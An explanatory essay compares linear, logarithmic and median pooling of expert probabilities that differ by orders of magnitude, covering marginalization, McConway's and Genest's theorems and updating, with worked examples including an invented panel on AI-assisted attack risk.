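# Linear, logarithmic and median pooling of expert probabilities that differ by orders of magnitude

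## How do the three pooling rules work, and when do they disagree?

Opinion pooling combines several people's probabilities for the same event into one probability, which is needed when someone consults more than one expert but has to act on a single figure. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) gives the examples of climate panels that report to governments, juries that must reach a verdict, and statisticians who merge the results of separate studies. Three rules are common. The linear pool is the arithmetic average of the experts' probabilities. For a yes-or-no event, the logarithmic pool is the geometric mean of their odds. The median pool is the middle probability when the experts' probabilities are sorted by size.

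The choice between the three rules matters a good deal for rare catastrophes, where experts can differ by a factor of a hundred, though it hardly matters on many other questions. In an invented example, five experts estimate the probability that an AI model's help leads to a catastrophic attack within a year. Their answers are 0.01%, 0.02%, 0.05%, 1% and 1%. The linear pool is 0.416%, the logarithmic pool is 0.100% and the median pool is 0.05%, so the highest result is more than eight times the lowest. A developer that had promised extra safeguards above an annual risk of 0.2% would have to add them only under the linear pool.

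### Odds, log odds and orders of magnitude

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 50% corresponds to odds of 1 to 1, and a probability of 1% to odds of 1 to 99, or about 0.0101. For rare events, the odds nearly equal the probability because 1−p is close to 1.

Log odds are the logarithm of the odds. They are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it, and they have no lower or upper limit. The base of the logarithm doesn't affect the pooled probability, but base 10 is convenient here because one unit then equals one order of magnitude in the odds.

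| Expert | Annual probability | Odds | Log odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | −4.000 |
| B | 0.02% | 1 to 4,999 | −3.699 |
| C | 0.05% | 1 to 1,999 | −3.301 |
| D | 1% | 1 to 99 | −1.996 |
| E | 1% | 1 to 99 | −1.996 |

As probabilities, the answers of the three sceptics, A, B and C, are all just above zero. A and C differ by 0.04 percentage points, while C and D differ by 0.95, which makes the disagreement among the sceptics look trivial. In log odds, the same two gaps are comparable in size, at 0.7 and 1.3 units.

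### The formulas, applied to the panel

Suppose n experts give probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ and have weights w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, which are nonnegative and sum to 1. A larger weight gives an expert more influence, and Dietrich and List suggest that weights could reflect competence. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2024) describe three epidemiologists who put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. With equal weights, the linear pool is 50%. If the third epidemiologist gets a weight of 1/5 because her research is not directly on polio, and the others get 2/5 each, the pool drops to 46%.

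Analysts can also weight experts by their accuracy on test questions whose answers the analysts already know. The five experts on the AI panel have no record on such questions, so each gets a weight of 1/5.

The formula for the linear pool is

linear pool = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The panel's five answers add up to 2.08% (0.01% + 0.02% + 0.05% + 1% + 1%), so their average is 0.416%.

The logarithmic pool is the probability P whose log odds equal the weighted average of the experts' log odds:

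log[P/(1−P)] = w₁ log[p₁/(1−p₁)] + … + wₙ log[pₙ/(1−pₙ)]

The log odds in the table add up to about −14.99 and average −2.998. Undoing the logarithm gives odds of about 1 to 996, or a probability of 0.100%.

The median pool is the answer at which the running total of the weights, added from the lowest answer upwards, first passes one half. On the panel the total is 0.2 at A, 0.4 at B and 0.6 at C, so the median is C's answer, 0.05%.

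With an even number of experts, the median can fall between two answers. The usual convention is to take their midpoint. When the two answers differ by orders of magnitude, the result depends heavily on whether one takes the midpoint of the probabilities or of the log odds.

Dietrich and List trace the linear pool to Stone in 1961, "or even Laplace". They refer readers to Genest and Zidek's classic review, *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986), for a comparison of the linear and logarithmic pools.

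### Why the geometric mean needs normalising

The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each outcome, then divides each mean by the sum of the means so that the results add up to 1. The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. Some authors describe the pool as the geometric mean alone, but Elkin and Pettigrew's example of the epidemiologists shows why the division is needed. The, probabilities of eradication are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, and their geometric mean is about 0.438. The probabilities of no eradication are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, and their geometric mean is about 0.458. The two means add up to only 0.896. Dividing each by that sum gives 48.9% for eradication and 51.1% against.

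The same step works with any number of outcomes, provided that they exclude one another and cover every possibility. The general formula for an outcome j is

P(j) = c × p₁(j)^w₁ × p₂(j)^w₂ × … × pₙ(j)^wₙ

where c is whatever constant makes the results add up to 1. With three or more outcomes the answer can depend on how finely one lists them.

With two outcomes, the normalising constant cancels when the pooled probabilities are converted to odds. If G is the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities p, and H is the geometric mean of the complements 1−p, logarithmic pooling gives the two outcomes probabilities G/(G+H) and H/(G+H), so the pooled odds are G/H. A ratio of geometric means equals the geometric mean of the ratios, so G/H is the geometric mean of the experts' own odds, p/(1−p). Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives three equivalent descriptions of this rule: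 a normalised geometric mean of probabilities, a geometric mean of odds, and an arithmetic mean of log odds.

Normalising raises the geometric mean of the AI panel's five probabilities only slightly, from exactly 0.1% to 0.1003%. The raw geometric mean is a close approximation when probabilities are small, but not when events are likely, as the epidemiologists' missing ten percentage points show.

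### Why the rules agree near 50% and part near zero

Suppose three experts answer 40%, 50% and 60%. Their odds are 2/3, 1 and 3/2, which multiply to 1, so the logarithmic pool is 50%, as are the linear and median pools. The three match exactly because the answers are symmetric around 50%, but the linear and logarithmic pools stay close even when answers in this region are lopsided, because log odds rise almost in a straight line through the middle of the probability scale. The steps from 40% to 50% and from 50% to 60% each add 0.18 units, and averaging log odds in this region gives nearly the same result as averaging the probabilities.

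Near zero, the log-odds scale is far from linear in probability. Going from 1% to 11% covers 1.09 units, about six times as much as a ten-point increase near 50%. Going from 0.01% to 0.1% covers a full unit, even though the difference is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Two examples from the literature lie between the easy case and the AI panel. Neyman imagines a meteorologist whose weather models put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), a paper on learning weights for the logarithmic pool, has an example with two experts, one at 0.1% and one at 50%.

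| Answers | Linear | Logarithmic | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 50%, 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20%, 60%, 70% (polio) | 50% | 49% | 60% |
| 10%, 25%, 70% (hurricane) | 35% | 31% | 25% |
| 0.1%, 50% (two experts) | 25% | 3% | 25% or 3% |
| 0.01%, 0.02%, 0.05%, 1%, 1% (AI panel) | 0.416% | 0.100% | 0.05% |

The epidemiologists' median is ten percentage points above their linear pool, a factor of only 1.2. The highest hurricane forecast is seven times the lowest, and the pooled results differ by a factor of 1.4 at most. For the two experts, the linear pool is eight times the logarithmic pool. Their median depends on the convention used for an even number of forecasts. It is 25% if one takes the midpoint in probability and 3% if one takes it in log odds.

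When every answer is below 50%, the logarithmic pool cannot exceed the linear pool, because the log odds curve is concave throughout that range. The median has no fixed place in this order and can exceed both.

### How far one expert can move the result

With equal weights, the linear pool cannot fall below the highest answer divided by the number of experts, because no probability is negative. (With unequal weights, this floor is the largest product of an expert's weight and answer.) On the AI panel, E's 1% alone guarantees at least 0.2%, and D and E together guarantee 0.4%. If A, B and C had all answered zero, the linear pool would have fallen only from 0.416% to 0.4%. The floor is useful to someone who thinks D and E may be right, but not to someone who suspects that they gave 1% only because it was the smallest number that came to mind.

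The logarithmic pool has no floor of this kind. On a panel of five, multiplying or dividing one expert's odds by ten multiplies or divides the pooled odds by the fifth root of ten, about 1.58. The table below shows the effect of changing one answer at a time.

| Change to the panel | Linear | Logarithmic | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.416% | 0.100% | 0.05% |
| A goes from 0.01% to 0.001% | 0.414% | 0.063% | 0.05% |
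| E goes from 1% to 10% | 2.22% | 0.162% | 0.05% |
| C goes from 0.05% to 1% | 0.606% | 0.183% | 1% |

Lowering A's probability by a further factor of ten barely changes the linear pool, while raising E's by a factor of ten multiplies the pool by more than five. The median doesn't change in either case, because neither A nor E crosses the middle. But it can jump when an expert does cross, as the last row shows. The panel has a cluster of low answers, a cluster of high answers and nothing in between, so one expert moving from the low cluster to the high one raises the median from 0.05% to 1%, a factor of twenty, which puts it above the linear pool.

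Neyman gives an example where the logarithmic pool's sensitivity to low answers is an advantage. A monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and gives that bed a probability of 0.04% and each of the others 49.98%. A second expert does the same with the second bed. Taken together, their observations mean the monster is almost certainly under the third bed. The linear pool leaves that bed at 49.98%, whereas the logarithmic pool raises it to 94.6%. The logarithmic pool does well here because each expert's low number is based on having looked under the bed. An expert on AI-assisted attacks who answers 0.01% may have no comparable observation behind the figure, but the logarithmic pool treats both kinds of low answer the same way.

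Zeros expose the same weakness. If one expert answers 0% and nobody answers 100%, the logarithmic pool is zero, whatever the others answer. If one expert answers 0% and another 100%, the pool is undefined. Dietrich and List therefore restrict the rule to experts who give every possibility some positive probability. An analyst who receives a zero in a survey has to drop it or replace it with a small number, and the choice of number affects the logarithmic pool. If A had answered zero, the logarithmic pool would be 0.040% with one in a million as the substitute and 0.010% with one in a billion. The linear pool would be about 0.414% either way.

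### An approximation for large panels

The size of the gap has a simple formula when many experts answer and their answers are lognormal, meaning the logarithms of the answers follow a bell curve. Let s be the standard deviation of the base-10 logarithms. About two thirds of the experts lie within a factor of three of the median when s = 0.5, and within a factor of ten when s = 1.

A bell curve is symmetric, so the average of the logarithms equals their median. For small probabilities the logarithmic pool and the median pool therefore coincide. The linear pool approaches the mean of the lognormal distribution, which exceeds its median by a factor of exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation in natural logarithms. Converting from powers of ten means setting σ = 2.303 s, and the result is

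linear pool ÷ median pool ≈ exp(2.65 s²)

The ratio is 1.9 for s = 0.5 and 14 for s = 1. It depends on the square of the spread, so a modest increase in disagreement can change it a lot.

The excess comes from very few experts. With s = 1, half of the linear pool comes from the roughly one expert in a hundred whose answer is more than about 200 times the median. A small panel drawn from the same population will usually include no such expert, and its linear pool will then fall well below the formula's value. Occasionally it will include one, and its linear pool will be far above that value. The formula therefore describes large surveys better than committees of five. On the AI panel, s is about 0.85 and the predicted factor is 6.7, while the linear pool is actually 4.1 times the logarithmic pool and 8.3 times the median.

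Those two ratios differ because the panel's answers are skewed on the log scale. Two experts gave answers ten times the geometric mean, and no answer is close to it. The logarithmic pool depends on the mean of the logarithms and the median pool on their median, so the skew makes the two pools differ, here by a factor of two.

The formula also breaks down as answers approach 100%, because a lognormal distribution extends past that limit. With a median of 10% and s = 1, it gives a linear pool of 140%. Even with a median of 1%, the same spread implies that about one expert in forty would give a probability above 100%.

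## Does the pooled risk change when an outcome is split into parts?

The five experts on the AI panel each answered one yes-or-no question. In risk assessments, analysts often ask experts for separate probabilities, such as for a pathogen being released on purpose and for one escaping by accident, and then add them. The linear pool gives the same total whether the analyst adds before or after pooling. With the logarithmic and median pools, the two results can differ by a factor of five or more, even when every expert's probabilities add up to the same total.

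### The two conditions

A partition is a list of mutually exclusive outcomes that covers every possibility. If at most one release can happen in a year, "deliberate release, accidental release, neither" is a partition. Merging the first two outcomes gives a coarser partition, "release, no release".

A pooling rule satisfies marginalization if merging outcomes before pooling always gives the same result as merging them afterwards. In the example, the pooled probability of "release" on the coarse list must equal the sum of the pooled probabilities of "deliberate" and "accidental" on the fine list.

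Unanimity preservation requires that if all experts give an event the same probability, the pool also gives the event that probability. Elkin and Pettigrew call this the local version of the condition. Their global version is weaker because it applies only when the experts agree about every event. The logarithmic pool meets the global version but not the local one.

The linear pool meets marginalization and local unanimity preservation. Write pᵢ(D) and pᵢ(A) for expert i's probabilities of a deliberate and an accidental release, q for a probability on which all experts agree, and Σ for a sum over the experts. Then

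Σ wᵢ[pᵢ(D) + pᵢ(A)] = Σ wᵢpᵢ(D) + Σ wᵢpᵢ(A)

Σ wᵢq = q Σ wᵢ = q

The first line is marginalization. The second is unanimity preservation, and it holds because the weights sum to 1.

### Two experts and two routes

Suppose a security analyst gives 1% to a deliberate release and 0.01% to an accidental one, and a biosafety officer gives the reverse. Both put the total at 1.01%.

| | Deliberate | Accidental | Neither | Total risk |
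|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security analyst | 1% | 0.01% | 98.99% | 1.01% |
| Biosafety officer | 0.01% | 1% | 98.99% | 1.01% |
| Linear pool | 0.505% | 0.505% | 98.99% | 1.01% |
| Logarithmic pool over three outcomes | 0.101% | 0.101% | 99.80% | 0.20% |
| Logarithmic pool over two outcomes | – | – | 98.99% | 1.01% |

The geometric mean of 1% and 0.01% is 0.1% for each route. For "neither" it is 98.99%, since the experts agree. These three means add up to 99.19%, and dividing each by that sum gives 0.101% for each route and 99.80% for "neither". The total risk is then 0.20%, a fifth of the 1.01% that both experts gave. If the analyst had asked only about a release of any kind, the same rule would have given 1.01%.

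The gap comes from disagreement about where the risk lies. Define an expert's share for a route as the fraction of that expert's total risk that falls on it. Before normalising, the logarithmic pool's total for the separate routes is

(geometric mean of the experts' totals) × (sum over routes of the geometric mean of the shares)

Here the shares are 99% and 1% for one expert and 1% and 99% for the other. Their geometric mean is 0.099 on each route, so the second factor, which is the sum of these means, is 0.198 and cuts 1.01% to 0.20%. This factor cannot exceed one, because a geometric mean is never larger than the corresponding arithmetic mean, and the arithmetic means of the shares add to one. It equals one only when all experts divide their risk among the routes in the same proportions.

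So experts can disagree by any amount about the size of the risk without causing this problem. If all five members of the AI panel split their risk between two routes in the same ratio, the logarithmic pool stays at 0.100%. If instead the three sceptics put nine tenths of their risk on deliberate release while D and E put nine tenths of theirs on accidents, the pooled risks for the two routes add up to 0.062%, even though no expert's total has changed. That's a much milder effect than the factor of five above, and probably closer to what a real panel would produce.

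Splitting the case where an outcome does not happen raises the outcome's pooled probability. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, Rodrigo and Stefan each give 50% to "no rain" but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. Logarithmic pooling over heavy rain, light rain and no rain raises the agreed 50% to about 51.5% (they print 0.52). The increase can be much larger. Suppose two experts agree on a 1% chance of catastrophe, and an analyst splits "no catastrophe" by whether interest rates rise. If one expert gives a rise 99% and the other gives it 1%, the logarithmic pool puts catastrophe at 4.8%. If the analyst also splits "catastrophe" by interest rates, and both experts regard catastrophe and interest rates as unrelated, the pool returns to 1%.

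### Three routes and the median

A comparable example for the median requires three experts, each giving 1% to a different route and 0.01% to the other two.

| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | None | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 98.98% | 1.02% |
| Second expert | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.98% | 1.02% |
| Third expert | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 98.98% | 1.02% |
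| Median | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 98.98% | 1.02% |

If experts agree on an event's probability and an analyst pools that event directly, the median equals the agreed value. All three experts put the total at 1.02%, so the median total is 1.02%, and the median for "none" is 98.98%. But the three route medians add up to only 0.03%. With "none" included, the four medians add up to 99.01%, so they are not a probability distribution.

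An analyst could divide each median by 0.9901 to make them add up to 100%, but this hardly helps. The total for the three routes stays at 0.03%, and "none" rises to 99.97%, which is no longer the value that the experts agreed on and the median had preserved.

Adding the route medians can also overstate the total risk. If three experts each give 1% to two routes and 0.01% to the third, and each gives the low figure to a different route, every expert's total is 2.01% but the medians add up to 3%.

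Like the median, the geometric mean of the odds can give probabilities for the parts that don't add up to the total when each event is pooled separately. In the two-route example, it gives 0.100% for each route but 1.01% for the total. The logarithmic pool avoids this by normalising over all the outcomes in a partition, but its answer then depends on which partition is used.

### McConway's theorem

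Only linear pools meet both conditions when there are at least three possible outcomes. Aczél and Wagner showed this in 1980 and McConway in 1981, as Dietrich and List recount in their survey. No refinement of the logarithmic or median pool will therefore meet both. The theorem assumes that the rule accepts any coherent set of probabilities from the experts, including zeros, and always returns a coherent set. It requires only the global version of unanimity preservation.

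McConway also proved that marginalization is equivalent to eventwise independence, the condition that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event. If merging outcomes makes no difference, an analyst can merge everything except the event of interest into a single alternative, which leaves only the experts' probabilities for that event to pool. Conversely, if each event has its own formula that uses only the experts' probabilities for that event, dividing the other outcomes differently cannot change the result.

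The proof has three steps. Take outcomes a, b and c.

1. The same formula applies to every outcome. Suppose all experts give b a probability of zero. Unanimity then makes the pooled probability of b zero, so "a or b" must have the same pooled probability as a. The experts' probabilities for "a or b" and for a are also identical, so those two events share one formula. Swapping a and b shows that b shares it too. Call the formula D.
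2. D respects addition. If x is the list of the experts' probabilities for a, and y the list for b, then x + y is their list for "a or b". Coherence requires D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y).
3. Only weighted averages respect addition everywhere. With a single expert, a hundred steps of 1% add up to 100%, so D(1%) must be one hundredth of D(100%), and the same argument covers every other fraction. D cannot jump between fractions because adding a nonnegative probability never lowers it. With several experts, their list of answers is a sum of lists in which all but one entry is zero, so D is a sum of terms wᵢpᵢ. The weights sum to 1 because the pool must be 100% when every expert answers 100%.

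The argument fails at the first step when there are only two outcomes, because "a or b" is then certain and there is nothing left to merge. To be coherent, the pooled probabilities of an event and its complement only have to add up to 1, and they do under both the logarithmic and median pools. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the linear pool for a single yes-or-no question that nobody plans to split.

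Unanimity is needed as well as marginalization. A rule that gives the experts 80% of the weight and a fixed historical distribution the other 20% satisfies marginalization, because it is a weighted average. But if all the experts answer 1% and the historical figure is 0.1%, the pooled probability is 0.82%, which violates unanimity.

### Committees that pool only some events

The classical theorem assumes that the committee pools probabilities for every event it could form from the outcomes. But a committee might want the probabilities of a blizzard and of an interest-rate increase, and have no use for the probability of "a blizzard or an interest-rate increase". Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, dropped the assumption. They call the set of events for which the committee wants probabilities the "agenda", and require only that it include the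 negation of each of its events.

Whether the pool must still be linear depends on how the events on the agenda are logically connected. The connections are enough to require linearity if the agenda consists of three or more mutually exclusive routes, "none of them", and the negations of all these events. Any pool that satisfies eventwise independence and preserves unanimous certainty must then be linear, even if nobody asks for the total.

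For events with no logical connections, Dietrich and List need a stronger unanimity condition, which covers beliefs the experts may hold but haven't stated. Suppose each expert's probabilities for three unrelated events add up to 100%. Every expert could then be privately certain that exactly one of the three will happen. Under the stronger condition, the pooled probabilities must be compatible with that belief, so they must also add up to 100%, which restores the addition requirement. Anyone who finds the condition too demanding can keep a nonlinear rule for such events.

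Nested events are an exception. An example is "at least a thousand deaths", "at least a million deaths" and "at least a billion deaths", where each event includes the next. Dietrich and List prove that nonlinear rules can work on agendas of this kind. The median works because coherence here requires only that the pooled probability fall as the threshold rises, and the median falls when every expert's probability does. A survey limited to thresholds can therefore report medians without contradiction. If it also reports medians for the bands in between, such as "between a thousand and a million deaths", the results can contradict each other, because medians for mutually exclusive outcomes need not sum to the median for the combined outcome.

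### How much weight should the condition carry?

The usual defence of marginalization is that a risk estimate shouldn't depend on how the outcome is split into parts. If two teams apply the same rule to the same experts' beliefs and get 1.01% and 0.20% because one used a longer form, the difference doesn't seem to reflect anything about the world. Dietrich and List add that under eventwise independence, someone who controls the agenda cannot manipulate the group's probability of snow by adding hail to the list. The logarithmic pool often allows this kind of manipulation. A developer who wanted a lower risk figure could get one by listing more routes, as long as the experts disagreed about which routes mattered.

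Critics can challenge the unanimity half of the argument because, as Dietrich and List point out, agreement deserves less deference when experts have different private information. In the two-route example, suppose the security analyst has detected a group planning an attack, the biosafety officer has found a faulty laboratory, and each used 0.01% as a default for the route they had not studied. Someone who knew all this would put the total near 2%. Now suppose instead that each expert had carefully examined the route they gave 0.01%, and used 1% as a default for the other. The combined evidence would then support about 0.02%. The agreed 1.01% is wrong in both cases. The logarithmic pool's 0.20% lies midway between 2% and 0.02% on the log scale, but the rule uses no information about which case is true.

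Linear pooling doesn't allow each specialist to have more weight on their own subject. Dietrich and List note that if an expert's weight varies from event to event, the pooled probabilities can stop adding up. Giving the security analyst full weight on attacks and the biosafety officer full weight on accidents produces 2% for the two routes combined, while any weighting of their totals produces 1.01%. I think this is the most serious practical drawback of the two conditions, since people usually convene a mixed panel because its members know about different things.

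Another reply is that a pool need not behave like one person's beliefs. Dietrich and List distinguish a consensus, which all members adopt as their own opinion, from a compromise, which they use only when acting for the group. A table of medians need not even be a compromise if it is only meant to describe what a typical expert thinks about each route. This defence works only as long as nobody acts on the numbers. In the three-route example, an insurer that priced $1 million of cover by the medians would sell a policy on each route for $100, collecting $300 in total. It would also be willing to buy a policy on all three routes together for $10,200. The payouts on the policies it sold and the one it bought would cancel whatever happened, so it would be certain to lose $9,900.

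The more promising reply, at least for the logarithmic pool, is that one partition may be privileged. Dietrich and List observe that there seems to be no reason why the pooled probability of "snow or wind" should depend only on the experts' probabilities for that artificial combination, and not on their views about snow and wind separately. In a companion paper, Dietrich and List (2013) propose pooling the probabilities of "basic" events first and using the results to constrain those of "derivative" events. This doesn't automatically favour the logarithmic pool, because under several sets of assumptions their approach leads back to linear pooling on the basic events.

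It can also be hard to say which events are basic. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg study people who watch different tosses of the same coin and then pool either their probabilities for the next toss or their probabilities for the coin's underlying bias. The choice matters a great deal for rare events. Suppose two engineers start by treating every failure rate of a device as equally likely. One then sees no failures in 998 trials, and the other sees 98 failures in a separate 998. Their probabilities that the next trial will fail are 0.1% and 9.9%, and the logarithmic pool of these is about 1.04%. If the engineers instead pool their distributions over the failure rate logarithmically, the result implies a 5% chance that the next trial will fail. This equals the linear pool of their predictions, and Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that the two match for a wide family of starting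 beliefs when the samples are equal in size.

Here the failure rate is a good candidate for the privileged partition, because it is what both engineers were trying to learn. There is rarely such a clear reason to privilege one list of attack routes. One modeller may divide attacks by weapon and another by type of attacker, and the experts may have reasoned in neither way. The case for requiring marginalization is strong when the list is largely a matter of convenience, and weaker when there is a good independent reason for one partition. No rule that draws on more than one expert can also combine marginalization with both unanimity preservation and external Bayesianity, the condition that updating on shared evidence before or after pooling makes no difference.

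### Risk models that add up attack routes

When a model has separate attack routes, a team can either add up each expert's routes and pool the totals, or pool each route across experts and add up the results. Only the linear pool guarantees the same answer both ways, so a team that uses the logarithmic or median pool has to choose an order and should report its choice. If the decision depends on the total, pooling the experts' totals is the safer default, because when the experts agree on the total, the pooled figure matches it. The team can still publish pooled figures for each route, with a warning not to add them up.

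Linear pooling gives the same result whether probabilities are added before or after pooling, but this does not hold for multiplication, and many models also multiply the probabilities of stages within a route. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an attempted attack at 10% and its chance of success at 1%, while another answers 1% and 10%. Both imply a 0.1% risk of a successful attack. Pooling each stage linearly gives 5.5% for both stages and a product of 0.30%, three times the risk implied by either expert's answers. Pooling each stage logarithmically gives about 3.2% for both stages and a product of 0.105%, close to the 0.1% that both experts' answers imply.

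McConway's theorem still holds here, because it concerns the probabilities of events, and "success if attempted" is a conditional probability. A linear pool of the complete outcomes keeps the risk at 0.1%, puts the chance of an attempt at 5.5%, and implies a 1.8% chance of success if attempted. To get the linear pool's consistency, a team therefore has to work out each expert's probability for every complete route, from attempt to catastrophe, before averaging.

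## Does it matter whether experts update before or after pooling?

After a committee pools its experts' probabilities, it may receive new evidence, such as a published test in which an AI model gives working instructions for a weapon. The committee can update the pooled probability, or it can have each expert update and then pool the results. With the linear pool, these two methods can give answers as far apart as 83.5% and 50.0%. The logarithmic pool always gives the same answer either way, as long as the experts agree on how strong the evidence is.

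### Bayes' rule and external Bayesianity

Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In odds form it is

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the event will happen, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event will not. An expert at 1% has odds of 1 to 99. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises those odds to 20 to 99, a probability of 16.8%. The same evidence moves an expert from 0.01% to 0.20%. Both experts move 1.30 units on the base-10 log-odds scale, which is why Neyman treats log odds as units of the strength of evidence.

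A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if updating every expert on shared evidence and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. Madansky proposed this condition in a 1964 RAND memorandum, *Externally Bayesian Groups*, which introduces the axiom that a group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian. The condition assumes that the experts share a likelihood: they agree on how probable the evidence is under each possible outcome, though they may disagree about how probable each outcome is.

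Elkin and Pettigrew motivate the condition with the example of a company board that is liable for an injury if its collective probability of causing one was above some threshold. If the order of updating and pooling matters, the board could be liable under one order but not the other, even though its members' beliefs and evidence are the same.

### Two experts and one piece of evidence

Suppose two equally weighted experts put the risk of a catastrophe at 1% and 0.01%. The table shows the pooled risk after evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20, and after much stronger evidence with a ratio of 1,000.

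| Rule and likelihood ratio | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 20 | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| Linear, 1,000 | 83.5% | 50.0% |
| Logarithmic, 20 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Logarithmic, 1,000 | 50.1% | 50.1% |

With the stronger evidence, the experts' probabilities rise to 91.0% and 9.1%, which average 50.0%. Pooling first gives 0.505%, or odds of about 1 to 197, and multiplying those odds by 1,000 gives a probability of 83.5%.

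The logarithmic pool passes because a factor K that multiplies every expert's odds oᵢ also multiplies their weighted geometric mean:

(K o₁)^w₁ × … × (K oₙ)^wₙ = K^(w₁ + … + wₙ) × o₁^w₁ × … × oₙ^wₙ = K × (pooled odds)

The last step needs the weights to sum to 1.

The linear pool's discrepancy is small while every expert's probability stays low. Bayes' rule multiplies every expert's odds by the same likelihood ratio, and at low probabilities this multiplies the probabilities, and therefore their average, by nearly the same factor. Reassuring evidence about a rare event therefore produces little discrepancy. With a likelihood ratio of 1/20, the committee gets 0.0254% if it pools first and 0.0255% if it updates first. The discrepancy becomes large when evidence is strong enough to convince some experts but not others that the catastrophe is likely.

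Dietrich's *A theory of Bayesian groups* points out that a group can be led into a certain loss if its answer depends on whether experts update before or after pooling. Suppose the stronger evidence would appear with probability 0.9 if a catastrophe is coming and 0.0009 if not, and the committee trades at prices set by its linear pool. Before the evidence appears, the committee would pay $83.54 for a contract that pays $100 in a catastrophe and is fully refunded if the evidence never appears. If the evidence does appear and the experts revise their probabilities, the committee would sell the contract for $50.04. A trader can also sell the committee, for 11 cents, a bet that pays $20 if the evidence appears. The committee then loses 11 cents if the evidence never appears and $13.61 if it does.

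### Genest's theorem and the exception for yes-or-no events

Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that under certain regularity conditions only the logarithmic pool, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1, is externally Bayesian. Later authors often omit the conditions when they cite the result. *LLM-Prior* (2025), a framework for eliciting and combining prior distributions, prefers the logarithmic pool mainly because it is externally Bayesian, and describes it as the only rule with this property.

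One of the theorem's conditions, stated in *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015), is that the pooled value for an outcome depends only on that outcome and on the experts' probabilities for it, apart from the normalising constant. With two outcomes, every pooling rule meets this condition, because an expert's probability for one outcome determines their probability for the other. The theorem therefore requires at least three outcomes.

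For a single yes-or-no event, the median of an odd number of experts is also the same whether they update before or after pooling. Shared evidence multiplies all the experts' odds by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change and the same expert stays in the middle. On the five-expert AI panel, that expert is C, at 0.05%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises the median to 33.3% and the logarithmic pool from 0.100% to 50.1%, in either order. The linear pool gives 80.7% if the update comes after pooling and 48.2% if it comes before.

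More generally, a rule for a yes-or-no event meets the condition if adding the same amount to every expert's log odds adds that amount to the pooled log odds. Taking the single highest answer meets it, as does averaging the log odds after dropping the highest and lowest answers. The condition counts against the linear pool here, but an analyst cannot use it to choose between the logarithmic pool and the median, which differ by a factor of two on the AI panel.

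The median does not extend to three outcomes in the same way. Suppose three experts give outcomes a, b and c probabilities in the ratios 8:8:1, 2:1:1 and 8:2:1. The median odds are 2 for a against b, 2 for b against c, and 8 for a against c. To be coherent with the first two, the odds for a against c would have to be 2 × 2 = 4.

*Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) characterises all externally Bayesian formulas and gives conditions under which they reduce to a geometric average. Without such conditions, other rules can also be externally Bayesian. For example, a committee could double the pooled odds of catastrophe every time as a precaution, because doubling before or after multiplying by the likelihood ratio gives the same result. Unanimity preservation rules this out, because experts who all said 1% would get a pool of about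 2%.

Weights could also depend on the pattern of disagreement. Shared evidence leaves the ratio between two experts' odds unchanged, so a rule that gave less weight to anyone whose odds were a hundred times everyone else's would treat the same expert as an outlier before and after the update. Dietrich notes that rules with varying weights can satisfy the condition in the classical setting, where every probability and likelihood is above zero. His theorem excludes them because it also requires the condition to hold for evidence that makes some outcomes impossible. The theorem assumes a finite number of outcomes, more than two, at least one of which every expert considers possible. It also assumes that the rule responds continuously to the experts' probabilities and returns equal probabilities when every expert considers all outcomes equally likely. Under these assumptions, only logarithmic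 pools whose weights sum to 1 satisfy the condition.

### Reweighting the linear pool

The usual defence of the linear pool is that its weights should change when evidence arrives. If a weight is the chance that an expert has the right model, an expert who gave the evidence a higher probability should gain weight once it appears. Let mᵢ be the probability that expert i gave to the evidence. Bayes' rule then sets the new weights as

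new wᵢ = wᵢmᵢ / (w₁m₁ + … + wₙmₙ)

In the example with evidence probabilities of 0.9 and 0.0009, the expert at 1% gave the evidence a probability of

0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.0009 = 0.00989

The same calculation for the expert at 0.01% gives 0.00099, about a tenth as much. The weights therefore change from 0.5 each to 0.91 and 0.09. Averaging the updated probabilities of 91.0% and 9.1% with these weights gives 83.5%, the same answer as pooling first.

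This always works. Write a for the probability of the evidence if the event will happen. Expert i's updated probability is pᵢa/mᵢ, and multiplying it by the new weight cancels mᵢ. The reweighted pool is

a × (w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ) / (w₁m₁ + … + wₙmₙ)

which is Bayes' rule applied to the original linear pool.

Dietrich calls the failure to update by Bayes' rule a "death penalty" for averaging, if one accepts the Bayesian paradigm. But he also assumes that the group's probabilities are a fixed function of its members' current ones. Reweighting drops this assumption, because two groups with the same current opinions can have different pooled probabilities if their members' past predictions differed. This is easy to accept if the pool represents an analyst's uncertainty about which expert is right, but harder if it is meant to represent what the members now think.

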